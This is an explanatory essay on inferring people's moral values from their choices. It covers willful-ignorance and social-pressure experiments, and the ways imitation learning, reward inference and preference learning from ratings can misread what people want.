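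This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the experiment with people didn't test whether those beliefs help to reveal unknown values. Reddy and colleagues tested that only on simulated agents in a grid world. A standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed to recover the agents' rewards, while a two-stage method that inferred the beliefs first recovered the rewards accurately. A third method, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards together without any known goals, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect if behavior alone can't separate beliefs from rewards.

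The two-stage method requires beliefs that stay the same over time and across tasks, so it suits a player with settled misconceptions better than a beginner whose beliefs are still changing. It also requires the learner to know how the world really works. In the more realistic tasks, the imagined worlds differed from the real one in at most seven numbers, a far simpler kind of error than most people's false beliefs about food.

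### Why uncertainty can help

An observer can learn more about a person's values when she is uncertain than when she is fully informed. Suppose the canteen labels every sausage correctly, and the office worker eats the meatless ones and refuses the meat. Her colleague learns that c is above 1 but not how far above, because the worker would do the same if c were 2 or 200.

Now suppose the kitchen mixes its meat and meatless sausages and posts p, the day's chance of getting meat. She eats one whenever pc is less than 1, so she switches from eating to refusing at p = 1/c. If she accepts a 15% chance and refuses a 25% chance, c lies between 4 and 6.7.

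Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result for choices between two acts. One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is certain, every competent doctor does the same thing. If it is doubtful, the probability at which a doctor starts to treat shows how she weighs a missed heart attack against needless treatment. To find that threshold to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, an observer needs about

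log(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions, where d measures how often cases close to the threshold come up. If the posted chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 184 lunches would locate the office worker's threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. With a threshold of 20%, that would place c between about 4.5 and 5.6. If every sausage is certainly meat or certainly not, d is zero and no number of lunches is enough.

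The same method can compare concerns. If the office worker refuses beef at a 20% chance but fish only at 50%, she gives beef a moral weight of 5 and fish a weight of 2, assuming she enjoys them equally. Laidlaw and Russell propose a similar comparison to check whether a doctor applies different standards to patients with and without insurance.

Uncertainty hid the office worker's values in the first sausage example but not here, because her colleague now knows the probability she is acting on. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the learner and the decision maker both know how the evidence relates to the truth, which is a form of the rational expectations assumption. If the office worker distrusts the kitchen and halves every figure it posts, she will switch at a posted 40%, and her colleague will infer a c of 2.5 when it is really 5.

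They also assume that people minimize their expected loss, so that a 20% chance of harm counts for exactly twice as much as a 10% chance. Someone who refuses to take any risk of eating meat violates this assumption. Some other departures from ideal reasoning are less of a problem. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, a learner given that information can still infer her threshold. Under further conditions, a learner can infer the threshold without being told which measurements she ignores, though this may take many more decisions.

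### Telling a random half

The most direct way to test whether ignorance explains a choice is an information experiment, in which a researcher tells a random half of a group the relevant facts and compares what the two halves do. Some commuters also gained information from the London Underground strike, but only because it forced them to change what they did.

Suppose 200 people use the canteen, and the cook privately tells a random 100 of them that the sausage is pork. 35% of those he tells eat it, compared with 60% of the others. The difference of 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, is the estimated effect of the message. If everyone enjoys the sausage equally, starts out thinking there is a 10% chance it contains meat, and believes the cook, the two figures also show how concern, c, is distributed. About 35% of diners have a c below 1 and would eat the sausage knowing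 it is pork. Another 25% have a c between 1 and 10 and would eat it only if they thought it was probably meatless. The remaining 40% have a c above 10, so even a 10% chance of meat puts them off.

The experiment measures how many people's behavior ignorance explains, but it can't identify those people because each person is in only one half. A diner who keeps eating after the message may still care. For example, a woman with a c of 1.5 will keep eating if she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the cook is right. Asking people before and after the message how likely they think its claim is to be true would separate those who don't mind from those who don't believe it and those who already knew.

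### Messages that do more than inform

A message can also change behavior without correcting a belief. It may draw attention to a fact people already knew, as Conlon found, or make them feel judged. It may also persuade them to care more. If the cook shows a film about pig farming, a woman whose c was 0.5 may have a c of 2 afterward. She will then give up the sausage, as would a woman who had always cared and had just learned what was in it.

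One check is to look at choices where the person already had the facts. The canteen's beef stew has always had a clear label. If the diners the cook told about the sausage also stop eating the stew, the news can't be the reason, and the cook's message has probably raised their concern or embarrassed them.

Another check is to vary the fact while keeping the message the same. The kitchen could randomly serve pork sausages on some days and soy ones on others, with the cook announcing which it is in the same neutral words each time. If people respond to the fact, telling them should lower consumption on pork days and raise it on soy days. If consumption falls on both, the announcement itself puts them off. Shame could still explain part of the drop on pork days, because a diner who hears "pork" loses the excuse of not having known, and some people stay ignorant to keep that excuse.

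A harder problem is that someone may know all the facts but lack the moral concept needed to see why they matter. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, an employer could know what a supervisor said and did to the women in his office and see only bad manners. More detail about the supervisor's conduct might have changed nothing. An information experiment would have classed this employer with one who understood that the conduct was wrong and didn't care.

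The formula pc doesn't account for missing concepts. The employer's p is already 100%, because he has no doubt about what happened. His c is zero in the sense that the wrong plays no part in his decision, but this doesn't show how much weight he would give it if he could recognize it. The method of Reddy and colleagues would also miss the problem. It allows for people being wrong about the effects of their actions, but it assumes that they divide the world into the same situations as the learner does.

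A researcher could teach the concept to a random half of such employers and see who acts differently, but the result would be ambiguous. An employer who begins to protect his staff may have cared about them all along and now sees what that requires, or the lesson may have given him a new concern. If a value is what someone would pursue when informed, which explanation is right depends on whether being informed includes having the concept. His earlier conduct offers some evidence. If he had always stepped in when he saw customers bully his staff, he probably already had the concern and lacked only the concept that connected it to the supervisor.

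## Separating moral concern from social pressure and self-image

Even if the office worker knows what is in both dishes, can get either and doesn't choose from habit, she may be taking the lentils because her colleagues are watching. Having her eat alone removes that pressure, but she still knows what she chose, and she may take the lentils to keep thinking of herself as someone who is kind to animals.

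Experimenters have therefore given people a way to escape a moral demand without helping anyone, to see who takes it. Suppose a volunteer stands at the canteen's only door collecting for an animal shelter, and the office worker gives $2. Let c be what the shelter's gain is worth to her in dollars, and r what she would pay to avoid the discomfort of refusing. She gives if c + r is greater than 2. If the canteen opens a back door, she can avoid the discomfort without giving, so she keeps giving only if c alone is greater than 2. If she starts leaving by the back door, she would not have given the $2 without the pressure.

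If she keeps giving when she could use the back door instead, she may still feel pressure, but she would have given out of concern alone. The test assumes that using the back door has no downside for her and ends her discomfort. Critics have disputed the second assumption since the early experiments of this kind.

### Watching Elaine

*Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981) reports one of the best-known experiments, run by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues. Each of 44 female students watched what looked like live television of a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks. Elaine, who was an actor on videotape, reacted so badly that the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining shocks. Students in one group could leave if they refused, while those in the other had to watch the rest. To increase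 empathy for Elaine, Batson and colleagues told half of the students that her values and interests were much like their own.

| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt they had little in common with Elaine mostly helped when refusing meant watching her suffer, and mostly left when they could. They seem to have wanted to end their own distress. Students who felt similar to her mostly helped whether they had to stay (82%) or could leave (91%), which Batson took as evidence that empathy makes people want the sufferer to be better off. Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 82% and 91% is one person. Among students who could leave, only 18% of those who felt little in common with her helped, which is eight fewer people than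 in the group that felt similar.

But a student can leave the room and still think about Elaine all evening. If empathy makes people expect to feel guilty or sad afterward, helping may be the only way to avoid those feelings. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that empathic people help to lift their own sadness. When they convinced participants that a drug had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping couldn't cheer them up, empathic participants helped less.

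Batson's group then gave people other ways to avoid feeling bad without helping. In 1988 they gave people an excuse by saying that most others had declined to help. This reduced helping among people who felt little empathy, but not among those who felt a lot. In 1989 they led people to expect that something else would soon cheer them up, and the empathic ones still helped as often. In *Altruism or Psychological Escape* (2009), Eric Stocks and colleagues led some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need, and the empathic ones still helped.

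These experiments make each selfish explanation less likely, though a critic can always suggest another, or a combination. For example, Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that empathy makes people see part of themselves in the other person, so helping her is no longer selfless. This objection is weaker than the earlier ones, because a student who takes painful shocks because she feels at one with Elaine still cares what happens to Elaine.

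### A button that shows the consequences

Batson's students couldn't avoid learning that Elaine was suffering. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people avoid that kind of knowledge in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Their dictators chose between two options, A and B, with these payoffs:

| | Dictator gets | Receiver gets if interests conflict | Receiver gets if interests agree |
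|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline version, dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, because choosing B cost them $1 and gave the receiver $4 more. In the hidden-information version, they knew their own payoffs and that the two cases were equally likely. They could find out which case applied by clicking a button, at no cost.

Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, summarizes the results. In the baseline version, 74% of dictators chose B. In the other version, 44% never clicked the button, and 86% of those took the $6. Among dictators who clicked and discovered a conflict, 25% took the $6. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, break down the original data by case. When interests conflicted, 37% of choices were fair, half the baseline share.

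Utility functions that depend only on the two payoffs, like those that fit Andreoni and Miller's subjects, can't explain why people decline to learn how their choice affects a stranger's payoff. Someone willing to give up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more should be glad to find out for free whether that is the choice they face. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. They called the opportunity to act selfishly without appearing selfish *moral wiggle room*.

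The original experiment compared 19 dictators with 16, so the drop of 36 percentage points has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Larson and Capra also wondered whether dictators were just avoiding the extra click or the delay. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the receiver's payoffs and one that didn't, so that both choices took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. They had only 27 dictators, but many researchers have since repeated the experiment.

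### Asking and being told

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided free information about how their choices affected someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants had to ask for the information than when everyone received it. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two of the researchers put the share of altruistic choices at 55% for people who received the information and 39% for people who had to ask.

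To find out why people stayed ignorant, the researchers compared participants who had asked for the information with those who had received it automatically. Both groups knew the same facts when they chose, but those who had asked made the altruistic choice seven percentage points more often. More generous people were therefore more likely to ask, which would not be the case if people stayed ignorant only because they overlooked the button that revealed the information.

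Sorting also helps show how many people give only when they can't avoid knowing. Of every 100 participants, 55 are altruistic when they are given the information. When they have to ask for it, 60 ask, and about 37 of those (62%) are altruistic. Assuming that asking doesn't itself make people more generous, another 18 would have been altruistic if told but didn't ask. They make up about a third of the people who are altruistic when everyone is informed.

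The researchers conclude that people stay ignorant at least partly to protect themselves from their own judgment. Their comparison rules out inattention alone, but not a mixture of inattention and indifference. Suppose a third of people overlook the button, whatever their values, and a quarter of the selfish people who notice it don't press it because the answer wouldn't change what they do. Then 41% stay ignorant, 62% of those who ask are altruistic, and altruistic choices fall from 55% to 37%. These figures are very close to the real ones, although nobody in the example is looking for an excuse.

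### Excuses, oversights and rules

The example works because even a generous person who doesn't press the button has no reason to choose B. Both options give the receiver $3 on average, and A pays the dictator a dollar more. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) makes this objection to the meta-analysis. Ignorance leads to selfish choices whatever caused it, so those choices don't show that people wanted an excuse.

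Their own experiment followed 878 people through several decisions over ten days. In one type of decision, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fairer split between two charities and one that gave more in total. In the last, one option was better for one charity and made no difference to the other. Participants made each decision once with all the payoffs visible and once with some hidden behind a button.

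Twenty-three percent of participants left the payoffs hidden when their own money was at stake. But 20% did so when choosing between charities, where they had no selfishness to excuse, and 13% when there was no difficult choice to make. The option to stay ignorant shifted choices by about 12 percentage points both when participants' own money was at stake and when they had to weigh fairness against the total.

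Because the same people made all the decisions, tho Pesch and colleagues could look for patterns within each person. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when the participant's own money was at stake, 33% came from people who never pressed the button in any decision, which suggests inattention. Another 19% came from people who never pressed it when they faced a tradeoff, perhaps because they dislike hard choices. People who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake made 41% of these decisions. About half of that group also showed the full pattern of excuse-seeking, being generous when they had full information but selfish when they could avoid it.

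Excuse-seeking therefore explains about 21% of these decisions if only the full pattern counts, and up to 41% if the consistently selfish members of the group also stayed ignorant to feel better. The true share could be even higher, because someone who ignores the button out of boredom in one decision may welcome the excuse in another. Ignorance was less common in this study than in most such experiments, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The study still gives good reason to doubt that everyone who avoids looking is seeking an excuse.

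Changing the default gives ambiguous evidence about why people stay ignorant. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published experiments. In one experiment (Grossman, 2014), ignorance became much rarer when people had to choose it actively, and rarer still when they had to opt out of seeing the information. Inattention could explain this, but a default also makes a better excuse, because someone who merely failed to press a button can tell herself that she didn't think of it. Inattention alone does not easily explain why people readily press the button to see the information when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice.

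People may also be following a rule that is easy to satisfy when they are uncertain. In *Objective and subjective compliance*, Spiekermann and Weiss (2016) distinguish people who feel bound by what is true from people who feel bound only by what they believe. Suppose the office worker's rule is never to eat what she *knows* to be meat. She can eat the unlabeled sausage with a clear conscience, and she has no reason to ask the cook, since the answer could only rule out her lunch. If her rule is never to eat meat, she has to ask before eating it.

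Spiekermann and Weiss illustrate a way to test this with an employer who feels obliged to reward good work with a bonus. He can ask two clients about an employee who is leaving. One, a friend of the employee, replies only if there is something good to report. The other, a foe, replies only if there is something bad. If the employer's obligation depends on how well the employee actually performed, he will ask both. If it depends only on what he believes, and his rule sets the same bonus unless he is nearly certain about the performance, he will ask only the foe, because a bad report saves him money and silence leaves the bonus unchanged. In a laboratory version of this choice, they found evidence that people select information this way.

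Their result counts against the idea that people value ignorance for its own sake, since people seek out news that lowers their obligations. It doesn't show that they hold the convenient rule in good faith. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow (2000) in which pairs of people each stuffed ten letters into envelopes, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one of them with more money per letter. Better-credited people who divided their pair's earnings kept 59% on average. They then divided money between two strangers in the same position and again favored the one with the higher credit, although they gained nothing from it. People who had only divided money between strangers split it equally. Some participants had apparently persuaded themselves that a rule that suited them was fair.

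### Other people's opinions or one's own

An excuse can protect a person's reputation, ease their conscience, or do both. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) criticize Dana and colleagues for not distinguishing clearly between the two. They propose separating expected damage to one's image in others' eyes from expected guilt and from changes in what people think is socially acceptable.

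Researchers can isolate the effect of other people's opinions by varying what the receiver knows while the dictator knows everything. In 2012 Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 members of the public play a dictator game on a German newspaper's website. Dictators had either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. A dictator with €3,000 could give €500, half of the smaller sum, and look fair to a receiver who didn't know the total. According to Spiekermann, 7.6% of dictators with the larger sum gave exactly €500 when receivers wouldn't learn the total, compared with 2.6% when they would. The dictators knew the total in both cases, so the additional 5% must have cared what the receiver thought.

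*Reluctant altruism*, by Vu and Molho, describes a 2006 study in which Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes found a larger effect. Dictators could divide $10 with a receiver or leave with $9, in which case the receiver would never learn about the game. Leaving makes no sense for someone who wants money, because they could keep all $10, or for someone who wants to help, because the receiver gets nothing. Yet 40% of dictators left, compared with almost none when receivers would never learn where their money came from.

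Choices in the hidden-information game seem to depend more on conscience. In an experiment by Catherine Molho and colleagues with 7,978 participants in 20 countries, altruistic choices were 20 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information. Publishing their decisions online made almost no difference to how much they gave. People prone to guilt gave more in every version of the game, but their giving fell more when they could stay ignorant. Vu and Molho conclude that reluctant giving comes mainly from guilt. Publishing the decisions was a weak test of shame, though, because they appeared under pseudonyms.

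### A warning on the doorknob

Fundraising is a good place to test these ideas outside the laboratory because charities put people under pressure every day. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent solicitors to 7,668 households near Chicago to collect for a local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

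Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut this share by about a tenth, and the flyer with an opt-out box cut it by nearly a quarter. The plain flyer didn't reduce the share of households that gave, which suggests that some people stayed in to give while others stayed away to avoid giving. With the opt-out box, the share that gave fell by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Almost all of the lost donations were $10 or less. Only one of the 7,668 households gave by mail or online, so the people who avoided the solicitor were not just choosing a more convenient way to give.

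DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated how much of the giving came from each motive. Leaving out gifts by mail, their model gives a householder who answers the door a utility of

U = u(W − g) + a v(g) − s(g)

W is the householder's wealth, g is the gift, u is the value of the money left over, and a v(g) is what the householder gets from giving, where a is the strength of the motive. The last term, s(g), is the discomfort of giving too little while the solicitor stands there. It is greatest for a refusal and shrinks steadily to zero as the gift approaches an acceptable amount. Someone who doesn't answer the door gives nothing and feels no discomfort.

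The estimated discomfort of refusing the hospital's solicitor was equivalent to losing $3.75. If $10 is an acceptable gift, each dollar up to that amount removes 37.5 cents of discomfort. The table applies this to three householders who get different amounts of satisfaction from each dollar they give, up to $10.

| Satisfaction per dollar given | If the solicitor surprises them | Overall gain or loss | If a flyer warns them |
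|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | Gives nothing | −$3.75 | Avoids the visit |
| $0.80 | Gives $10 | −$2.00 | Avoids the visit |
| $1.50 | Gives $10 | +$5.00 | Answers the door |

Two of these people give the same amount when the solicitor surprises them, but one of them wishes the solicitor had never come. That person still cares about the hospital at least a little, because in this example social pressure alone is too weak to get a dollar from someone who doesn't care at all. The pressure produces a gift by adding to a concern that would not have been enough on its own.

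To put such costs in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how much effort people make to be home for a visitor or to avoid one. They asked another 11,900 households to complete a survey, and varied its length, the payment and whether a flyer announced it. If people are home more often for a $10 survey, the increase shows how strongly their expectations of a visit affect whether they are home. From the combined experiments, the researchers estimated that 75% of the people they approached had no altruism toward the charities, that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the solicitor, and that the average visit for the hospital left a household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10.

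The researchers considered two other explanations. People may have taken the flyer as a sign of a poor charity, but that wouldn't easily explain why only small gifts declined. People may also have wanted to avoid seeing themselves as stingy, but 12% of households given an opt-out box ticked it, openly telling the solicitor to stay away. Both replies are reasonable, and the evidence for social pressure is strong.

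The other half of the split, which the model calls altruism, is less informative about morality because it includes concern for sick children, the pleasant feeling of having given, often called *warm glow*, and the prestige of being a donor. DellaVigna and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to separate these. The estimated satisfaction from each additional dollar given fell so quickly that the model predicts almost no gifts above $50. The researchers take this as a sign of warm glow, because the hospital could use a donor's sixtieth dollar just as much as the sixth. The results also concern only one extra request, and people who hid from this solicitor may have given generously to other charities out of real concern.

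### Why people who care might hide

Someone may avoid a request because they know it would move them. *Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) studied this outside a Boston supermarket with two main entrances. Over four days before Christmas, Salvation Army bell ringers stood at one entrance or both, and either just rang their bells or also said "please give" to passersby.

In an earlier version of *Avoiding The Ask*, based on more than 17,000 passings, Andreoni and colleagues reported that the spoken request raised donations by 75%. *Avoiding The Ask* also found that when one entrance was free of bell ringers, between 26.2% and 32.6% of shoppers avoided the spoken request, while hardly anyone avoided a silent bell ringer. Very few people went out of their way to find a bell ringer.

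Shoppers avoided the collectors who asked for money but not the silent ones, so they disliked more than the sight of a collector. They may have dreaded refusing someone face to face, as in the Chicago study. But the researchers suggest that a direct request also arouses empathy, and that people who foresee this stay away to keep themselves from giving. If so, the back door in the canteen changes c as well as r. The office worker who leaves by the back may have a c of zero while she isn't thinking about the shelter and a c of 5 once the volunteer speaks to her.

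An observer could easily misread why a past donor to an animal charity avoids its volunteer. She may fear a disapproving look, in which case her past gifts are weak evidence that she cares about animals. Or she may be unable to hear about abandoned dogs without donating, in which case her concern is real, though she'd rather avoid what triggers it. One way to tell these motives apart is to give her the facts about the dogs in private, with an untraceable way to donate. Empathy would still give her a reason to donate, but fear of disapproval would not.

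### The way the question is put

Image concerns can also distort measurements of how much someone cares. Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk, Luca Henkel and Jean Tirole compared two common methods in *Eliciting Moral Preferences* (2020). One asks a single question, such as whether the office worker would eat the meat for $5. The other gives her a list of prices, such as $1 to $20, and asks her to accept or refuse each one, knowing that one of her answers will be carried out. The list seems better because it shows the price at which she would agree to eat the meat.

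If people don't care about their image, the two methods should agree. Someone who would eat meat for $8 but no less will refuse $5 whether it is offered alone or on a list of prices. Concern for image makes people look more moral under both methods. In Bénabou and colleagues' model, the single question exaggerates morality more than the list does when image matters little, but less when image matters a lot. The list lets observers see the lowest price someone would accept, so people who want to look moral have a reason to hold out for more. If reputation matters enough, they will refuse every price on the list.

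An experiment tested this with nearly 700 people, who chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation that would save one human life on average. Some chose in private and others in a more visible setting. As the model predicted, which method exaggerated people's morality more depended on how visible the choice was. A researcher therefore can't correct for image by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's stated morality.

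This makes refusals at any price harder to interpret. They could come from a moral rule that no payment can override, or from a strong wish to look like someone with such a rule. Repeating the list in private would help tell the two apart, as long as the person wants to impress others rather than herself.

### Wanting to be good

Some people act generously even when they have these ways out. In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, paired participants were anonymous to each other and researchers couldn't tell who had made which choice, yet 39% chose altruistically when they could have avoided learning the facts. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, 61% chose the charity over themselves both when they saw all the payoffs and when they could have left some hidden. These results give an observer good reason to think that these people weren't acting mainly for an audience.

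People who press the button to learn which option helps the receiver, and then choose that option, may still be acting to protect their self-image. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who remembers choosing it, and it works less well the more she prides herself on her honesty. A woman who is very anxious to think well of herself will therefore press the button, learn that B helps the receiver, and choose it, just as a woman who only wants the receiver to have the money will.

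Concern for self-image counts as moral motivation if the person wants to be good, because that is a way of caring about what is right. If she wants only to believe that she is good, she is seeking approval, even if the approval is her own. For example, a woman who wants to be kind to animals needs to know what is in the sausage, because eating pork by mistake would defeat her purpose. If she wants only to believe that she is kind, she is better off not asking. The hidden-information game separates the two motives whenever ignorance would protect the belief.

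Philosophers disagree about how much concern for one's own goodness is healthy. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a good person should love himself, since he will then claim the noblest acts for himself and benefit others by doing them. Bernard Williams was more suspicious. In *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, he describes people whose attention has shifted from others' needs to their own generosity in meeting them. The office worker could satisfy Aristotle but not Williams if she cared about sparing animals mainly because it made her a better person. One way to find out whether this is her motive would be to see how she feels when someone else spares animals, since she would then have the result she wanted but none of the credit.

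Batson used a coin to study people's wish to believe themselves good. In a 1997 experiment, 20 students each assigned one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought flipping it was the fairest method. Ten students flipped it, and nine of those ended up with the better task. With a fair coin, nine or more would get the better task by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments, so some of them evidently ignored the result or flipped again. When Batson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1999, they seated some students in front of a mirror. Those who flipped the coin there gave themselves the better task only half of the time.

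## How systems that imitate people or fit their ratings go wrong

An observer who doubts a person's motives can test them by sending the audience away, restocking the meat or correcting the label. A computer program that learns from people usually has only a record that someone else made without trying any of these changes.

Suppose the canteen offers the office worker an assistant that orders her lunch. Its designers could have it copy what she does in each situation, which is called *imitation learning*. They could have it infer a reward function from her lunches and then order whatever scores highest. Or they could have it suggest two dishes at a time, ask which she prefers, and fit a reward function to her answers, which is a central method for training chatbots. Habit, constraint and ignorance can mislead all three designs, but in different ways.

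### Copying the wrong cause

A program that copies people learns to use anything that predicts what they do next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the second can drive. In the recordings, the light is nearly always on when the driver is braking, so the first network learns to brake when it sees the light. When that network drives alone, nobody presses the pedal to turn the light on, so it lacks the signal it learned to brake on.

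This mistake is known as *causal confusion*. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses it in two formulas:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

The "do" means that somebody switches the light on by hand, which gives a driver no reason to brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that this problem is also called the latching problem, because the copier latches on to traces of past actions.

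The same thing can happen in the taste office, where yesterday's lunch has no effect on today's. Since 90% of lunches there still match the day before, an assistant that sees only yesterday's lunch will learn to repeat it with probability 0.9. No rule based on that input predicts the office's records better. If the assistant then orders for a worker who would choose the vegetarian dish on 95% of days, it orders that dish with probability 86% on the first day, 65% on the fifth and 55% on the tenth. The probability falls because the assistant sees only its own last order, whereas the worker returned to the vegetarian dish after each exception because she preferred it.

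de Haan and colleagues produced this failure in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to what the copier could see. In three Atari games, for example, they printed it as a small number on the screen. The extra information made the copiers worse. They needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did. In Pong, the copier that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, but played worse.

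Dequan Wang and colleagues trained programs to drive in a realistic video game. A program that knew the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered only about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so that comparison is rough. Testing an imitating program on held-out records of human behavior can't reveal this fault, because the misleading correlation between the car's recent path and the driver's next action holds in those records too.

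As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then looked for the right subset by experiment. They tried two methods. The first was to let the network act on different subsets and compare the total rewards. In the two simplest tasks, this found the true causes within a few tens of trials. The second was to find situations in which the subsets led to different actions and ask the expert what to do. This helped in the simple tasks but not in the Atari games. A lunch assistant could use only the second method, because the first requires scoring trials, and the assistant would need to know what the office worker values to do that. It would have to ask her what she would order today if she had eaten meat yesterday, which is a hypothetical version of the forced lunch.

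### When the demonstrator saw more

A system that imitates people can also fail because it lacks information they had, whereas the driving network had the information it needed and used the wrong part of it. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film highway traffic. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watches.

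Suppose each day the canteen puts beef stock in one of two dishes, chosen at random, and labels it. The office worker reads the label and takes the other dish. The order log doesn't include the labels, so it shows her taking each dish half the time. An assistant that copies these frequencies perfectly will serve her beef stock on half the days. In Zhang and colleagues' numerical version of the highway example, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a system that copies the driver's frequencies perfectly averages 0.5.

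They then prove when copying is safe. If the copier sees everything the person acted on, and no hidden cause links the act to other parts of the situation, imitation gives the same average result as the person's own actions. If the person saw more, whether copying is safe depends on the causal diagram. Copying works if, once the arrows leading out of the act are erased, holding fixed some set of things the copier can see leaves no connection between the act and the outcome. If no such set exists, the diagram can't guarantee that copying will work.

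The beef stock fails this test because it affects both which dish she picks and how good that dish is for her. If she instead chose between two equally good dishes according to the song in her head, the assistant could safely ignore the song and pick each dish as often as she does.

A copier that passes the test does as well as the person it copies, even if nobody knows what she is trying to achieve. This makes imitation attractive when motives are unclear. But the copier only matches how well she did, and if the meat had always sold out before she arrived, she may not have done well by her own standards.

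Later work extended the criterion. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for imitating a series of decisions. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) covers dependences that disappear in some circumstances. In its example, a driver follows a speed limit that the copier can't see, which makes imitation impossible in general, but the limit would hardly matter in a traffic jam. All these results start from a causal diagram, so somebody has to decide which hidden causes to include in it.

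### Rewards that absorb the circumstances

Inferring a reward is supposed to help when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that a program copying Danish car buyers would have little evidence of how they would behave under a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what buyers wanted from their cars. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

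The inferred reward may wrongly include facts about the old circumstances. The standard example is the simulated ant robot used by Justin Fu and colleagues. After it lost two legs, copying its old sideways run was useless, but it still learned to crawl from a reward that depended only on its state. It did not learn to crawl from a reward that could also depend on its movements, because that reward combined the goal with the way a healthy ant reaches it.

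Inferring the wrong reward from someone's behavior can also do more damage than copying the behavior. Suppose the office worker likes both dishes equally but eats the vegetarian one on 90% of days because the meat usually sells out. A program that copies the worker orders the vegetarian dish on 90% of days. A program that infers a preference for that dish and maximizes the inferred reward orders it every day, even after the canteen starts stocking enough meat.

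Even so, inferred rewards have become useful in practice. Rawat and Rust report that the route preferences inferred for Google Maps improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. But a route planner mostly handles the same kinds of roads it learned from, so its success is weaker evidence of how well inferred rewards would work after a change like the ant's.

### Judging answers to one's own questions

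A program that learns from ratings avoids some of these problems because its designers choose what to ask. The program looks for the reward function that best fits people's choices between two answers, usually under the softmax rule. Causal confusion can still occur. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study that found it in three robot tasks, even when the program learned from many comparisons.

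Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyze ratings as if they came from a medical trial. The question and its two answers are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. The learner wants to know what people would choose if they saw other answers, and three assumptions are enough to find out:

- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one that this rater makes when given this question and these answers.
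- *No confounding*: which questions and answers people judge is unrelated to what they would choose.
- *Overlap*: every combination of question and answers has some chance of appearing.

The second assumption fails when people write the questions themselves, as chatbot users do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask more specialized questions than other users and prefer answers full of technical detail. Suppose experts prefer the technical answer 90% of the time and other people 30% of the time, and experts write 80% of the specialized questions. In the ratings, people who ask these questions will prefer the technical answer 78% of the time. That figure is accurate as long as the same people keep asking. If patients with a new diagnosis begin to ask specialized questions, a chatbot trained on these ratings will give most of them answers they don't want.

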